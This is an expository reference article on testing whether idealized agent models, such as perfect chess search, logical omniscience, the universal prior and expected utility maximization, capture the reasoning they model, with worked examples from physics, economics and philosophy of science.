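# Tests for whether an idealized agent model captures the reasoning it is meant to model

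## What an idealized agent model is

An idealized agent model describes a reasoner or decision-maker with abilities that no person or machine could have. The agent may know every theorem of mathematics, weigh every hypothesis that a computer could express, or pick the best option from a list of any length. Economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists use such models, some to predict behaviour and some to work out how one ought to think. Since nobody closely resembles these agents, each model raises the question of whether it isolates the ability it is about or describes something else.

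Ideal play is simple to define in chess. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) describes how a player could find a perfect move. The player lists every legal move in the present position, then every reply to each of those moves, and continues to the end of every possible game. This tree of moves is finite because the rules force each game to end eventually. The player marks every final position as a win, a draw or a loss for White, then works backwards, giving each earlier position the best result for White among the positions that can follow it if White is to move, and the worst if Black is to move. The present position then has an exact value, and any move that preserves that value is perfect.

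No machine can do this. Shannon estimated about thirty legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for each move and reply, and 10^120 variations over a forty-move game. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Hardware has become much faster in the seventy-five years since, but *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) still describes exhaustive search as impractical. When only a few pieces remain, programs can compute exact values by working back from finished positions. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used tables of five-piece endings and some six-piece ones, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). *Learning to Play* lists checkers, but not chess, among the fully solved games.

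The description of perfect play tells us something about playing well. It makes "the best move" a definite property of a move, and every practical program keeps its basic structure. Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead, scoring the resulting positions with a rough formula (nine points for a queen, five for a rook, one for a pawn, with adjustments for mobility and weak pawns), and carrying the scores back as in perfect play. Engines now far surpass human players, yet *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) finds that their search algorithms are largely unchanged. Much of the progress came from better scoring. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) explains that the strongest engines combine search with neural networks that estimate how good a position is.

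The description of perfect play leaves out how to choose which moves to explore, because a perfect player searches everything. A program that examined everything to a depth of three moves for each side would have to score about 10^9 positions, which Shannon estimated would take more than sixteen minutes a move, and it would still play weakly. By contrast, in one experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a master who was thinking aloud examined only 16 variations and 44 positions before choosing. Shannon therefore added a separate function to judge whether a move is worth exploring, with high marks for checks and captures and low marks for most quiet moves.

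A model of perfect play in chess also ignores how hard a position is to win. Every position is exactly a win, a draw or a loss, so a player with what Shannon called the "unlimited intellect" of game theory has no reason to prefer mate in one to the smallest winning advantage. Two such players would survey the pieces for a moment, and then either one would resign or they would agree a draw. Players who can blunder find it easier to win when they are a queen ahead than when they are a pawn ahead, so a sensible one aims for the larger advantage.

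Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* distinguishes two kinds of rationality. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the chooser's goals in the circumstances, however the chooser arrived at it. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Simon observed that an omniscient being faces no questions of computational efficiency, whereas the advice in chess books, apart from the catalogues of openings, is nearly all procedural. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) concluded that the only nontrivial theory of chess is a theory of procedures for choosing moves. That seems slightly too harsh on the trivial theory, which supplied the basic structure of the search and the definition of a mistake, but they are right that deciding which lines to examine requires a theory of procedures.

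### The parts of an agent model

An agent model has four parts: beliefs about the world, a set of options, values placed on the possible outcomes, and a rule for choosing an option based on the other three. Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954) illustrates them with a cook making an omelet. The cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequence of each act depends on whether the egg is good. Breaking it into the bowl, for example, gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and ruins the other five eggs if it is rotten.

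The *target capacity* of a model is the ability that the modeller wants to represent, such as learning from evidence or choosing under uncertainty. A model can be judged only against a specified target capacity, because the same model can suit one and fail another. For example, full search is an excellent model of what makes a chess move best, but a useless model of how to choose which lines to study.

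Four notions recur in all the models that follow, and the egg will serve for most of them.

The first is probability, understood as degree of belief, or *credence*. If the sixth egg came at random from a batch of fifty with one rotten egg in it, a reasonable credence that it is rotten is 2%, which leaves 98% for its being good. Credences in a claim and its denial have to add up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* shows why with the usual example of someone who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial. That person would pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will win, so they lose $5 whatever happens.

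The agent updates its credences on evidence by *conditionalization*. It drops every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scales up its credences in the rest by the same factor so that they sum to 1. For example, the cook might know that five of the fifty eggs float in water, the rotten one and four good ones. If this egg floats, the cook drops forty-five possibilities, and the credence that the egg is rotten rises to 1/5. In symbols, the credence in X after evidence E is P(X and E) / P(E), here (1/50) / (5/50).

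*Expected utility* is the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 6, a five-egg omelet 5, and no omelet 0, and washing a saucer subtracts 0.25. Before the water test, breaking the egg into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.98 × 6 = 5.88. Using the saucer has 0.98 × 5.75 + 0.02 × 4.75 = 5.73, and throwing the egg away has 5, so the cook should use the bowl. After the egg floats, the bowl's expected utility falls to 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and the saucer's to 5.55, so the cook should use the saucer. With these values, the saucer becomes the better choice when the chance of a rotten egg exceeds 5%.

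The last notion is *computability*. A quantity is computable if some program, given unlimited time and memory, would eventually calculate it to any desired accuracy. Perfect chess is computable in this sense, even though it would take 10^90 years. Some other well-defined quantities are not. Suppose a program counts upwards and stops at the first number with some chosen property. If no such number exists, the program will run forever, and watching it run will never establish that. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No amount of hardware could therefore achieve an ideal that requires an uncomputable quantity, which puts such an ideal further out of reach than perfect chess.

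### Three ideals

*Logical omniscience* means believing every logical consequence of what one believes, or giving probability 1 to every logical truth. The ordinary rules of probability require it. A logical truth holds in every possibility, and the credences over all the possibilities sum to 1, so the logical truth gets probability 1. Savage noted that this is very demanding, since a person who believed everything that the axioms of mathematics imply could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand and would not need to study mathematics.

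Ray Solomonoff proposed the *universal prior* in the 1960s as an answer to what credences should be before any evidence. It is a weighted mixture over everything a computer could generate, in which each extra bit of program length halves a program's weight. Suppose the data so far are 01010101, a ten-bit program prints 01 forever, and a thirty-bit program prints those eight digits and then only ones. Both programs fit the data, but the shorter one has 2^20 times the weight, so if these were the only two candidates, the odds that the next digit is 0 would be about a million to one. The full mixture is uncomputable, because finding the exact weights would require knowing which programs ever print the next digit.

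*Expected utility maximization* is the rule of always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. Anyone can follow it when choosing among three things to do with an egg. Savage noted that, taken to its logical extreme, the rule would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of life, in full detail, against every possible state of the world, and settle on one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and added that we cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. He proposed applying the rule to "small worlds", problems that someone has already cut down to a manageable size. He admitted that he could not formulate criteria for making the cut, and thought it might be a matter of judgment and experience. Much as in chess, the rule applies only after someone has decided what to consider.

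A model can also combine these ideals. AIXI, an agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, learns with a universal prior and maximizes expected reward with unlimited computation. AI safety researchers have used it in what they call unbounded analysis.

### Two meanings of "ideal"

An agent model can be ideal in two senses. It can be a simplification, like a frictionless plane, which makes calculation easier but isn't a standard for real surfaces to meet. It can also be a standard, like a perfect proof, so that falling short of it is a flaw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* uses the first sense when it lists omniscient and fully rational agents alongside frictionless planes as deliberate distortions that make a complicated thing tractable. Hájek and Lin (2017) have the second sense at least partly in mind when they call an ideally rational agent the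 "poster child" of Bayesian epistemology, the field that studies how credences ought to behave. Some philosophers, including Jennifer Carr, defend studying that perfect standard in its own right.

The two readings need different defences. A simplification is acceptable if it does little harm to the conclusion one wants to draw, while a standard is acceptable if there is good reason to hold reasoners to it, even when none of them meets it. A single model may need both defences, and it isn't always obvious which one a given assumption needs. For example, standard probability theory gives each credence an exact value. A person with vaguer opinions may be falling short of a standard, or the exact values may just be mathematically convenient.

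Savage also distinguished a theory of how people do choose from a theory of how they should. He thought his postulates described people's choices only crudely, and wanted them mainly as a standard for checking that his own decisions were consistent. Simon describes experiments in which people predict a random sequence that is 70% X's and 30% O's, with a reward for each correct guess. Guessing X every time is right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does it. People look for patterns and end up guessing X about 70% of the time, which makes them right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials. Expected utility maximization fails to predict this behaviour, but it looks rather good as a standard, since people who followed it would win more.

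An argument goes wrong when it defends an idealization as a simplification and then uses it as a standard of rationality. Suppose a theorist assumes, to keep the mathematics manageable, that an agent sees all the consequences of its beliefs at once. The theorist proves that such an agent never changes its mind without new evidence, which is a fact about the model. The theorist then calls a real scientist irrational for revising an opinion after a week of calculation and no new data. That criticism requires omniscience to be a standard, but the theorist defended it only as convenient. The opposite shift can also happen. When people don't choose as the model predicts, its defender replies that it was only ever a standard. When asked why anyone should accept the standard, the same defender points to how well the model fits behaviour.

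Savage restricted his theory to small worlds, but Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that modern Bayesians treat it as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. This is unfair to some Bayesians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys a long effort to weaken the theory's demands, for instance by letting people assign no credence at all to propositions they have never considered. Still, the mistake is easy to make, because the formulas look the same in a small world and a large one.

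### Six tests

The six smaller questions below make it easier to judge whether a model captures its target capacity. A "yes" counts in the model's favour on the first five and against it on the last.

- Limit test: as real reasoners get more time, memory and data, do their properties approach those of the ideal?
- Correction test: can one relax the false assumptions so that the conclusion survives or improves?
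- Irrelevance test: does the conclusion stay the same when the distorted details vary?
- Prediction test: does the model rule out some behaviour, and do quantities fitted in one setting predict what happens in another?
- Approach test: does a limited reasoner do better by coming closer to the ideal?
- Removed-task test: does the false assumption delete the problem that the capacity exists to solve?

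The test names are this reference's own, but the ideas come from philosophers of science and theorists of rationality, whom the later sections name with each test. Full search shows why a verdict has to mention the target. It fails the removed-task test as a model of selecting which lines to examine, since unlimited search leaves nothing to select, but it passes as a definition of the best move, because unlimited time does not change which move is best.

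## Abstraction, approximation and idealization

The omelet calculation simplified the cook in three ways, commonly called abstraction, approximation and idealization. It left out the cook's age and mood, which made no difference to the calculation (abstraction). It gave the cook a credence of exactly 2% that the egg was rotten, where a real cook would have had only a rough idea that the egg was probably fine (approximation). It also assumed that the cook could compare the options without effort, which no real cook can do (idealization). Philosophers disagree about exactly where to draw the lines between the three, and the disagreement matters for the six tests because a reason that justifies leaving something out may not justify assuming something false.

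### Omissions and falsehoods

Theories of justice, like theories of rationality, describe agents who do not exist. In *Abstraction, Idealization and Ideology in Ethics* (1987), Onora O'Neill recalls that Burke, Bentham, Hegel and Marx, who agreed on little else, all complained that certain ethical theories were too abstract. O'Neill thinks such complaints are often misdirected, because all language leaves things out, and people admire mathematics and physics for leaving out a great deal. According to O'Neill's *Justice, Gender and International Boundaries* (1989), critics are usually objecting to something false that a theory has added.

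For O'Neill, reasoning abstracts from a feature if its claims do not depend on whether people have that feature. It idealizes if its claims depend on people having a feature they may lack. If they do lack it, the reasoning "simply does not apply". One of O'Neill's examples of idealization is rational choice theory, which assumes a degree of information, coherence and calculating ability that no human being has. O'Neill allows, however, that people may come close to it in some kinds of shopping and gambling.

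O'Neill takes a more detailed case from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagines people who choose principles of justice without knowing their own social position, talents or aims in life, and he presents this as abstraction. But he also needs these people to care about later generations, so he suggests thinking of them as heads of families. O'Neill objects that this assumes a family in which one member's interests can stand for everyone's. If the interests of a husband and wife conflict, a theory built on that assumption can't help them resolve it, because it assumes there is no conflict, which is the fault the removed-task test is meant to detect.

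Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, defines idealization more narrowly, with examples mostly from economics. An idealization must be a falsehood that the modeller adopts knowingly and for a purpose, unlike an error or a lie. It must also involve some kind of perfection, often an extreme value such as zero or infinity, as with frictionless planes and immortal consumers. A model in which shoppers always compare exactly three brands would be false of most shoppers, but three is not an extreme, so the model would be an idealization only in a looser sense that Mäki also recognizes. Logical omniscience, the universal prior and unrestricted expected utility maximization all meet the narrow definition, because each assumes that a reasoner covers every case, which no real reasoner could do.

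Mäki also thinks that O'Neill was wrong to treat idealizations as false statements about the world. Suppose an economist sets a country's imports and exports to zero. The economist may mean that trade is too small to matter for the question, that the model applies only to countries with almost no trade, that the assumption simply makes the mathematics manageable, or that it is a first step that a later version of the model will drop. Each of these claims could be true even if the country does trade.

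The same model can therefore omit something in one use and misstate it in another. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that political economy considers people only as seekers of wealth who dislike work and want to enjoy luxuries now, and that it "makes entire abstraction" of their other motives. Mäki describes the same theory as implicitly assuming that the other motives have zero strength. Both descriptions seem fair. An economist who wants to know in which direction the desire for wealth pushes a price can ignore the other motives, but one who wants to predict the price itself can ignore them only if they are weak. Similarly, expected utility theory usually contains no term for the effort of thinking. It merely omits effort when it is used only to define which of three acts is best for the cook, but when it is used to predict what a tired cook will do in the next ten seconds, it assumes that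 thinking takes no effort.

So nobody can sort a model's assumptions into omissions and falsehoods just by reading them. This is less of a problem for O'Neill's definition than Mäki suggests, because O'Neill already asks what the reasoning depends on. They still differ over cases that almost fit a theory's assumptions. Taken strictly, O'Neill's rule would stop anyone from applying a theory of closed economies to a country that exports a single crate of apples. Mäki would allow it as long as the crate makes no important difference, which seems right.

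But it isn't always clear what counts as a near miss. A country that exports 0.1% of its output is close to having no trade, but it is much less clear that a computer with a billion times today's memory is close to having unlimited memory, since it is still infinitely far away.

### Norton's distinction

In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of physics John Norton (2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of the target itself. He defines an idealization as a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. An idealization in this sense need not involve extreme values. For example, a clay brick can be an idealization of a wooden block for studying how blocks stack, though it's a bad one for studying how they float.

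A body falling through thin air can illustrate both notions. Its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the drag. If it starts from rest, the solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

Early in the fall, when kt is small, the first term accounts for nearly all of the speed, so v = gt is a good approximation. With g = 9.8 m/s² and k = 0.01 per second, the speed after one second is 9.75 m/s, and the approximation gives 9.8 m/s. After a hundred seconds the speed is about 620 m/s, and the approximation gives 980 m/s, which is far too high.

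A formula that ignores air resistance is only an approximation for a body falling through air, but it exactly describes a different body, one falling in a vacuum. Introducing this second body promotes the approximation to an idealization. The reverse step is always possible, since one can drop the vacuum and keep the formula, but promotion sometimes fails. Biologists describe a growing colony of bacteria by the law n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), which is slightly wrong because the number of bacteria is always whole. The proportional error shrinks as the colony grows, but the law never becomes a description of an infinite colony, because for such a colony it reduces to infinity equals infinity.

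Norton uses simple shapes to show how an idealization can fail, but he starts with one that works. Cutting a ball of radius 1 in half and inserting a cylinder of length a between the halves makes a capsule with surface area 2πa + 4π and volume πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the ends matter less and less, and the ratio of area to volume approaches 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good idealization of a long capsule.

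Now let a sphere grow in every direction. A sphere of radius r has area 4πr² and volume 4πr³/3, so its ratio of area to volume is 3/r. The ratio is 1 at radius 3 and 0.01 at radius 300, and it approaches 0 as the radius grows. There is no infinite sphere with a ratio of 0, because a sphere consists of the points at some fixed distance from a centre, and no point in space is infinitely far from any other. The limit therefore doesn't describe a second system. It is a fact about the collection of finite spheres, and a good approximation to the ratio of the large ones.

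The ellipsoid is the most instructive case, because here the infinite object exists and has the wrong properties. Stretch a sphere of radius 1 along one axis until it reaches a distance a on either side of the centre, keeping its greatest width the same. Its volume is 4πa/3. For large a its surface area is very nearly π²a, so the ratio approaches

π²a / (4πa/3) = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36.

If the stretching continues without end, the shape becomes an infinite cylinder of radius 1, which has a ratio of 2. This is about 15% too low for a long ellipsoid, and stretching the ellipsoid further does not remove the error.

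The gap arises because an ellipsoid tapers, unlike a cylinder. Four-fifths of the way from the centre to the tip, an ellipsoid of this kind has a radius of 0.6, whether it is ten metres long or ten million. Thin sections have more surface for their volume, and they make up the same share of the length however long the ellipsoid gets. Stretching moves them further from the centre, and the infinite cylinder has no such sections.

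Physicists face the same risk when they treat a gas or a crystal as if it had infinitely many parts. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs. Any finite row conserves energy, and its present state fixes its future, but an infinite row can start to move spontaneously, with no source of energy. Physicists add conditions to exclude such behaviour, and they choose those conditions using what they already know about finite systems. Norton concludes that this kind of infinite system is dispensable. To confirm that it is a safe idealization, one must check that its properties match the limits of the finite systems' properties. Those limits already provide a usable approximation, so adding the infinite system brings no gain and may do harm.

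### The limit test

Norton's shapes suggest a test for models of an unlimited reasoner. For a given property, let f(n) be its value for a reasoner with resources n, such as n steps of computation, and let f(∞) be its value for the unlimited reasoner. *Unlocking Limits* (Nguyen and Frigg, 2020) calls the number that f(n) approaches as n grows the *limit value*, and calls f(∞) the *value at the limit*. If both exist, the limit is *regular* when they are equal and *singular* when they differ. A model passes the limit test for a property if the limit is regular.

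It can fail because the ideal does not exist, as with the infinite sphere, because the ideal has a different value, as with the cylinder, or because f(n) never converges. Norton's example of the last is a square that a printer divides into smaller and smaller black and white cells, half of each colour. From a distance the square looks more and more evenly grey, but some points keep switching between black and white, and no point ever turns grey.

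Perfect chess passes easily: the tree of moves is finite, so a program that searches deeply enough becomes the perfect player.

The result is less reassuring for a different task, in which a reasoner must judge whether each computer program eventually stops or runs forever. One simple method, J(n), runs the program for n steps, answers "stops" if it has stopped by then, and otherwise answers "endless". We then increase n.

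For any particular program, J(n) is eventually right. If the program stops at step 5,000, J(n) gives the wrong answer for every n below 5,000 and the right answer from then on. If the program never stops, J(n) is right from the start. The limit of the answers is therefore right about every program.

Each J(n) is computable, since it only runs a program for n steps and reports the result, but the perfect judge is uncomputable by Turing's theorem. Each J(n) also makes infinitely many mistakes, because infinitely many programs stop only after step n, while the perfect judge makes none. If 1 stands for "computable" and 0 for "uncomputable", the sequence is 1, 1, 1, …, so its limit value is 1, but the value at the limit is 0. Like Norton's ellipsoids, the judges approach an object that lacks a property they all have, in this case computability.

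Whether the perfect judge is a good model of a powerful real judge thus depends on the property. The limit is regular for the answer to any single question, but singular for whether the judge could be a machine and whether it ever errs. It is therefore correct to reason that a big enough computer would get a particular question right. Concluding that a big enough computer would be a nearly perfect judge of programs in general is the same mistake as reading the ellipsoid's ratio off the cylinder.

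A further difficulty is probably more important for a theory of reasoning. Each answer is eventually right, but no computable rule can determine when that has happened. Suppose a computable rule could take any program and return a number of steps after which J's answer would never change. One could run the program for that many steps and read off J's answer, which would be final and therefore right. That would be a computable way to decide whether any program stops, which the theorem rules out. The judge can tell that an answer of "stops" is final as soon as it appears, but in general it cannot tell whether an answer of "endless" is final.

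A limited reasoner can estimate pi from the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …. The sum never reaches pi, but the error is always smaller than the next term, so after 1,000 terms the reasoner knows that the error is below 0.002. The judge of programs, by contrast, has an estimate but no such bound on its error. The universal prior is also uncomputable, and it raises the same question of whether a reasoner can know how accurate its estimate is.

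### Translating from the model to the target

Norton advises being wary of infinite systems and using approximations instead. Nguyen and Frigg are more hopeful about models with extreme features, because they think such models shouldn't be read literally. When litmus paper turns red, a chemist uses a key that relates colours to acidity to infer that the liquid is acidic, not that it is red. Nguyen and Frigg propose that scientific models also come with keys, which convert a feature of the model into a claim about the target. A *limit key* converts an exact value in the model into a range for the target.

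One of their examples is a ski-jumper on a slope. In a model without friction, a jumper who starts from rest on a slope of angle θ travels ½gt² sin θ in time t. With a friction coefficient of μ, the distance is ½gt²(sin θ − μ cos θ). The difference, ½gt²μ cos θ, goes to zero as μ does, so the limit is regular. On a 35-degree slope, the frictionless jumper travels about 11.2 metres in two seconds. If the real μ is at most 0.05, friction shortens the distance by at most 0.8 metres, so the key yields the claim that the real jumper has travelled between 10.4 and 12.0 metres. That claim is true, although the model falsely assumes there is no friction. Friction does not have to be negligible, since more of it only widens the range.

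When the limit is singular, a limit key gives wrong answers. A staircase that rises one metre over a horizontal distance of one metre needs two metres of carpet, however many steps it has, because the vertical parts add up to one metre and so do the horizontal parts. In the limit of infinitely many steps, the staircase becomes a straight slope of length √2, or about 1.41 metres. Someone who models a staircase with many small steps as a slope will therefore buy about 59 centimetres too little carpet.

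Nguyen and Frigg therefore accept much the same condition as Norton, and disagree mainly about how much a model can do once it meets the condition. They also admit that scientists can rarely prove that it holds. Nobody can write down every force on a real skier, so scientists rely on background knowledge to estimate how wide the range should be. They have sometimes been wrong. Astronomers assumed that a small error in a planet's starting position would lead to a small one in its later path, until Henri Poincaré showed that with three bodies the paths can diverge widely. In such cases a limit key is reliable only for a limited time.

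The judge of programs falls between the skier and the staircase. For each program there is a number of steps beyond which J(n) and the perfect judge agree, so a limit key exists. But no general method can find that number, and a key with an unknown range is of little use to someone who needs an answer now. Experience may help with familiar programs. If a program normally finishes in a second and has been running for an hour, it is probably stuck. But that judgment relies on knowledge of the program and makes no use of the perfect judge.

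Strevens replies to Norton more directly in *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization*. Biologists often explain evolution with models that leave out chance, and they justify this by assuming an infinite population. Strevens considers a population split evenly between variants A and B of a trait, where A has an advantage that should raise its share to 60% in the next generation. Luck could easily produce a very different share among ten individuals, but among a thousand the share will almost certainly be near 60%. It seems to follow that the share would be exactly 60% in an infinite population.

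Strevens agrees with Norton that the chance-free model cannot literally describe an infinite population, because the share of A's is undefined if there are infinitely many A's and infinitely many B's. Half are A's if the two types are lined up alternately, but the same population can be lined up with two A's for every B, which makes the share two-thirds, since neither type runs out. Norton would say that the model is just a convenient approximation to a large finite population. Strevens finds this unsatisfying, because biologists treat such models as real explanations. For example, one model explains without appeal to chance why the gene for sickle-cell anaemia persists where malaria is common. Two copies of the gene cause the disease, but a single copy protects against malaria.

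Strevens instead builds the idealized model entirely out of finite ones. He starts with a model of a population of ten and removes every mention of its size, keeping only the rule that turns the shares in one generation into probabilities for the shares in the next. He does the same for populations of 25, 50, 100 and so on. These rules approach a limiting rule on which the expected share is certain, and that limiting rule is the idealized model. Biologists say it represents an infinite population, but only by convention, since the model contains no such population. Strevens thinks the convention is useful because it signals that population size and luck are irrelevant to what biologists are explaining.

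This concedes most of what Norton wanted, since everything in the idealized model comes from finite populations, but it still treats the limit as a legitimate model. Strevens also requires a measure of how similar two rules are, which matters a great deal for reasoners. Without one, we can't say that a series of rules approaches a limiting rule, and the right measure depends on what we want to explain.

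Whether the judges of programs approach perfection depends on the measure of error. If only programs up to some fixed length count, the judges do approach perfection, because there are finitely many such programs and J(n) gets all of them right once n is large enough. If a judge must be right about all programs, every J(n) fails, and by this measure later judges are no better than earlier ones. A theorist who wants to know what the right answers are can use the first measure and keep the perfect judge as an ideal. Neither measure helps explain how a reasoner should decide that it has computed for long enough, because the perfect judge never has to make that decision.

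## Correcting the false assumptions

The limit test starts with limited reasoners and works up towards the ideal. One can also start from the ideal, remove its false assumptions one at a time, and see what happens to its conclusions. In *Galilean Idealization* (1985), the philosopher Ernan McMullin traced this method to Galileo, who studied pendulums as if there were no air resistance and the string weighed nothing. Galileo knew that real pendulums were different. Their swings shrank over time and their timing did not quite fit his law, as Wayne recounts in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*. The simplification gave physicists a law to start from, and they added the missing details later.

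McMullin treated success at putting omitted details back into a model as evidence for the original model. He reasoned that the technique works only if the model "idealizes the real structure of the object" (quoted in Bakshi 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). Bakshi calls this "a cheap way out", and on its own the inference is rather hasty, because people can improve bad models too. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, for example, could match a planet's path more closely by adding circles to its orbit. McMullin therefore required that corrections not be ad hoc, meaning that there must be some reason for a correction besides the fact that it gives the right answer.

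Some simplifications are meant to be permanent. Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) uses "Galilean" for falsehoods that make a problem manageable and that scientists intend to remove when they can. A minimalist idealization keeps only the factors that matter most to some phenomenon, with no plan to restore the rest. In multiple-models idealization, scientists keep several incompatible models because no single one serves every purpose, as weather forecasters do with simulations. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, argue that each kind has its own justification. A theorist who assumes that a reasoner knows all of logic could be making any of the three. If the theorist says that the effort of calculation will be added later, the idealization is Galilean, and one can check whether anyone has added it.

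### The pendulum

Gravity pulls a pendulum of length L back towards the vertical, and its angle θ obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ.

This equation has no solution in elementary functions, but for small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ in radians. At 20 degrees, θ is 0.349 and sin θ is 0.342. Replacing sin θ with θ gives an equation that is easy to solve. In this approximation, one full swing takes T₀ = 2π√(L/g), however wide the swing. For a one-metre pendulum, this is about 2.01 seconds.

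The true period is slightly longer, because sin θ is smaller than θ and the real pull is therefore weaker than the simplified one. Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, credit Bernoulli with the first correction, in 1749. It multiplies T₀ by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the widest angle the pendulum reaches. At 20 degrees this adds about 0.8%, so a clock that relied on the uncorrected formula would lose about eleven minutes a day. Further corrections follow in a series:

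T = T₀(1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

At 90 degrees the true period is 18.0% longer than T₀. The first correction adds 15.4%, the second brings the total to 17.6%, and the third to just under 18.0%. Lima and Arun calculate that the small-swing formula is wrong by more than 0.1% above 7 degrees, while Bernoulli's version stays within 0.1% up to 41 degrees. A physicist can therefore know in advance how large the error is and make it as small as the job requires. The corrections all follow from the equation that the small-swing formula simplified, so they aren't ad hoc.

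Real pendulums also need corrections for things like air resistance and the stretching of the wire. *Simple Pendulum Revisited*, by Aggarwal, Verma and Arun, reports that Nelson and Olsson used eight or nine corrections to measure g to about one part in 10,000 with a simple pendulum. Aggarwal and colleagues' own experiment shows that corrections can depend on each other. Air resistance makes a wide swing shrink during timing, so a student who averages over forty or fifty swings and corrects for the starting angle is correcting for a wider swing than the pendulum had. They got the same value of g at every starting angle only when they allowed for both effects.

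Wayne argues that even the pendulum is not fully Galilean. If air resistance were proportional to speed, the small-swing equation would still have an exact solution. But part of the resistance on a real bob grows with the square of its speed. The usual step-by-step corrections then fail over long times, because they contain terms that grow without limit while the real swings die away. Physicists avoid this by assuming from the start that the pendulum keeps oscillating and that its swing changes only slowly. Wayne objects that this correction is ad hoc, because the assumption comes from watching pendulums and not from the equation of motion.

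That standard seems too strict. A computer can check the assumption without a real pendulum by solving the full equation numerically to any desired accuracy. But Wayne is right about the long run. A frictionless pendulum swings forever, whereas even slight air resistance eventually reduces the swing to almost nothing. The limit of zero air resistance is therefore singular over long times, and the frictionless model is a good guide only for a limited time.

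### Models that do not come apart

Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that many models allow this kind of repair. Scientists often begin with something simple, such as an equation from another field, so there is no list of deleted details to restore. Knuuttila and Morgan think philosophers instead imagine a scientist who begins with the full situation and simplifies it in steps that anyone could later retrace. The parts of a model may also depend on each other, so that changing one assumption breaks the rest.

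Knuuttila and Morgan take their examples from economics, where it is often easy to replace an average with a spread of values but much harder to replace perfect knowledge with partial ignorance, as Frank Knight's work shows. In 1921 Knight described an "economic man" with complete knowledge of the present and perfect foresight. Taking away his foresight could leave him with either of two kinds of ignorance that Knight distinguished: risk, where a person can at least write down probabilities, and genuine uncertainty, where a person can't. Knight later remarked that his economic man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence or power of reasoning. Knuuttila and Morgan conclude that correcting the model would mean putting intelligence in, which they call "a considerable problem in artificial intelligence".

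A farmer is choosing between wheat and barley. With perfect foresight of next year's prices, the farmer plants whichever crop will earn more. If the farmer knows only the probability of each price, the sensible choice is the crop with the higher average return. Replacing perfect foresight with known probabilities works well here. It adds only a little arithmetic, and the result is expected utility maximization with money as the utility. But if the farmer doesn't know the probabilities, or hasn't thought of everything that might affect the price, the farmer has to gather evidence, come up with possibilities and decide when to stop. Knight's original model contains nothing one could adjust to describe these steps.

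This is a strong objection to the idea that we can tell from a model how to correct it, but a weaker one to the idea that we can check a model, because a scientist can also build a better model from scratch and compare the two.

### Closeness to something more realistic

Luo and Chua (2026) argue roughly this in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. They agree with Knuuttila and Morgan that nobody can correct a model until it completely describes its target, because nobody has a complete description of anything. In the 1920s, for instance, physicists could not have added the inside of the proton to Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, because they had no theory of it. But McMullin had asked only for "gradually adding back the complexities". Luo and Chua propose that a model gains some justification whenever someone shows that it is close to something more realistic, which may be idealized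 in other ways.

What counts as "close" or "more realistic" depends on the purpose. A stick figure is close enough to a person for studying how arms and legs swing in walking, but useless for studying facial expressions. One item is more realistic than another if we have prior theoretical reasons to think it describes the target better in the respects that matter.

Their simplest example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other. The van der Waals equation relaxes both assumptions:

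(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

The constant b accounts for the molecules' volume and a for their attraction, and setting both to zero gives the ideal law. With the usual constants for carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the corrected pressure of one mole in 25 litres is about 0.4% below the ideal value. In half a litre, it is about 20% below. The van der Waals equation is itself inaccurate, and it treats molecules as featureless hard balls, but it is good enough to show that the ideal law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature.

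Black holes are a better reply to Knuuttila and Morgan, because physicists confirmed the model's conclusion even though they could not remove its simplifying assumption step by step. The first models assumed perfect symmetry, and they contained singularities, where gravity becomes infinitely strong. Physicists long suspected that the singularities were artefacts of the symmetry, but the equations were too hard to solve with the symmetry gradually relaxed. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead used a different kind of mathematics, which defines a singularity as a place where a path through spacetime ends. They proved that singularities occur under general conditions, without assuming any symmetry. Their theorems assumed that certain surfaces exist around a collapsing object, and later work showed that such surfaces do form under general conditions.

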